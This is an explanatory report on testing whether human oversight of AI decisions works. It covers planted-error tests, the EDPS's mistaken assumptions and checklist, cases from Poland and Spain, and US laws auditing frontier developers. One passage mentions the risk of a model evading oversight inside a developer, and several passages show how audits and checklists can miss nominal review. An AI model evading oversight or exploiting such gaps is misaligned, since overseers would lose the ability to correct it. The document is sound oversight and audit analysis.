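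In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining the AI's recommendation. These tests measure what the law aims to achieve. But the organisation needs people who know how to run experiments, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. A single study is often inconclusive, and the organisation may have to repeat the test when it updates the AI or replaces staff.

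The time a test takes depends partly on how realistic it is. Suppose a regulator required a catch rate of at least 70%, and an insurer's employees actually catch 80% of errors. The insurer would need about 120 planted errors to have a good chance of proving that it meets the standard. At three minutes a file, employees could review 120 flawed files in six hours. But people catch more errors when errors are common, so this test would overstate their usual catch rate. If only one file in twenty contained an error, as on an ordinary day, they would have to review 2,400 files, which takes 120 hours. Planting the errors in the normal queue would add only six of those hours, because employees would have reviewed the other 2,280 files anyway.

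Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would miss many instances of nominal review, where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. It would be safer to test the organisations whose mistakes could do the most harm, plus some chosen at random, as with sampling audits.

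A test also needs a pass mark, which the Act does not set. It requires only that oversight measures be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best available. They also point out that uncertainty about the rules may discourage small businesses from using AI.

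*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, because oversight that nobody assesses may leave people worse off.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and will supervise their use of AI under the AI Act. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make. It shows what a regulator is likely to doubt, though it does not interpret the law.

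| Subject | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected. It will hand over to a person in unusual cases. |
| How people and technology interact | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Reviewers have the authority to decide. People and machines do better together. Reviewers have working means to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for the system's defects. |
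| How people behave | Reviewers know what to do. They are able to do it. They have fitting intentions. |

Poland's employment service shows how several of these can fail together. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the algorithm's choice, so the service could have truthfully ticked a checklist item on whether they had the power to override it. But advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

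Explanations may not prevent blind acceptance of AI recommendations, although many organisations offer them as the remedy. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests first, and better information about the AI would not have changed that.

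The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, protecting them from reprisals when they override the system, and training them on real failures. It also calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs and for regular external audits that examine the reviewers as well as the software. One such audit, of a Spanish system called VioGén that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. As with any override rate, an auditor would have to re-examine some of the cases to interpret the figure. Other recommendations include sampling, four-eyes review, planted anomalies and Laux's six principles.

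In May 2026 the EDPS turned much of this into its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Many of its items call for tests, so it partly closes the gap between Langer and colleagues' two approaches. Under the checklist, institutions should measure how many errors their reviewers detect, test reviewers without the system's help, regularly introduce anomalies where this is harmless, and hire independent auditors. They should also set a maximum workload for each shift and let reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

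But an institution can tick "anomaly injections are introduced regularly" even if its staff miss nine out of ten of them, because the item only records that a test took place. The suggested sample of 10% of decision logs can also miss problems. An office that makes 200 decisions a month would check only 20, which could easily contain no errors even if 5% of all its decisions are wrong. The EDPS describes the checklist as an aid to reflection and says it is not a tool for formally assessing compliance. An institution that used it that way would need to add the results of each test and a minimum score.

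DLA Piper recommends that companies outside the EU institutions use the checklist too, particularly when buying AI. A buyer can ask the provider whether the system records overrides and the reasons for them, and whether the logs are complete enough to reconstruct a decision. If the insurer discovers after signing the contract that the logs are not complete enough, it may have no evidence to show a court.

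### Audits of AI developers

Several recent US measures focus on the third demand. They apply to companies that develop the most powerful AI models, not to the insurers and hospitals that use them. At these companies, human review includes approving risky code, checking what AI agents do and deciding whether to release a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Under the statute, the framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and how it manages the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. The company must follow its framework.

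The law therefore makes a developer's published promises legally binding. If its framework says that two people approve every high-risk change, skipping the second approval could break the law. But SB 53 does not require an outsider to check whether the two people read the code, and a developer that promises little about human review takes on few legal duties to carry it out. Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence, because a colleague is more likely than a regulator to know that reviewers are approving changes without reading them.

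Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and how much they reveal about human review will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who compares a company's framework with its approval records would find changes that lacked a second approval, but not changes that the second person approved without reading. To find those, the auditor would have to re-examine some of the changes or plant errors for reviewers to catch, and a duty to hold an annual audit does not by itself require either.

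The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should measure. Because the Accord is voluntary, the companies can also abandon an unwelcome audit more easily than they could under a state law.

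As of early December, none of the three measures clearly requires a test of human review itself, though the Accord's standards could still do so. Accountants issue two types of report on a company's controls. The first covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and the second also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. If the standards require only the first type, an auditor could confirm that a company's rules call for two people to approve its riskiest code without examining any approved changes.
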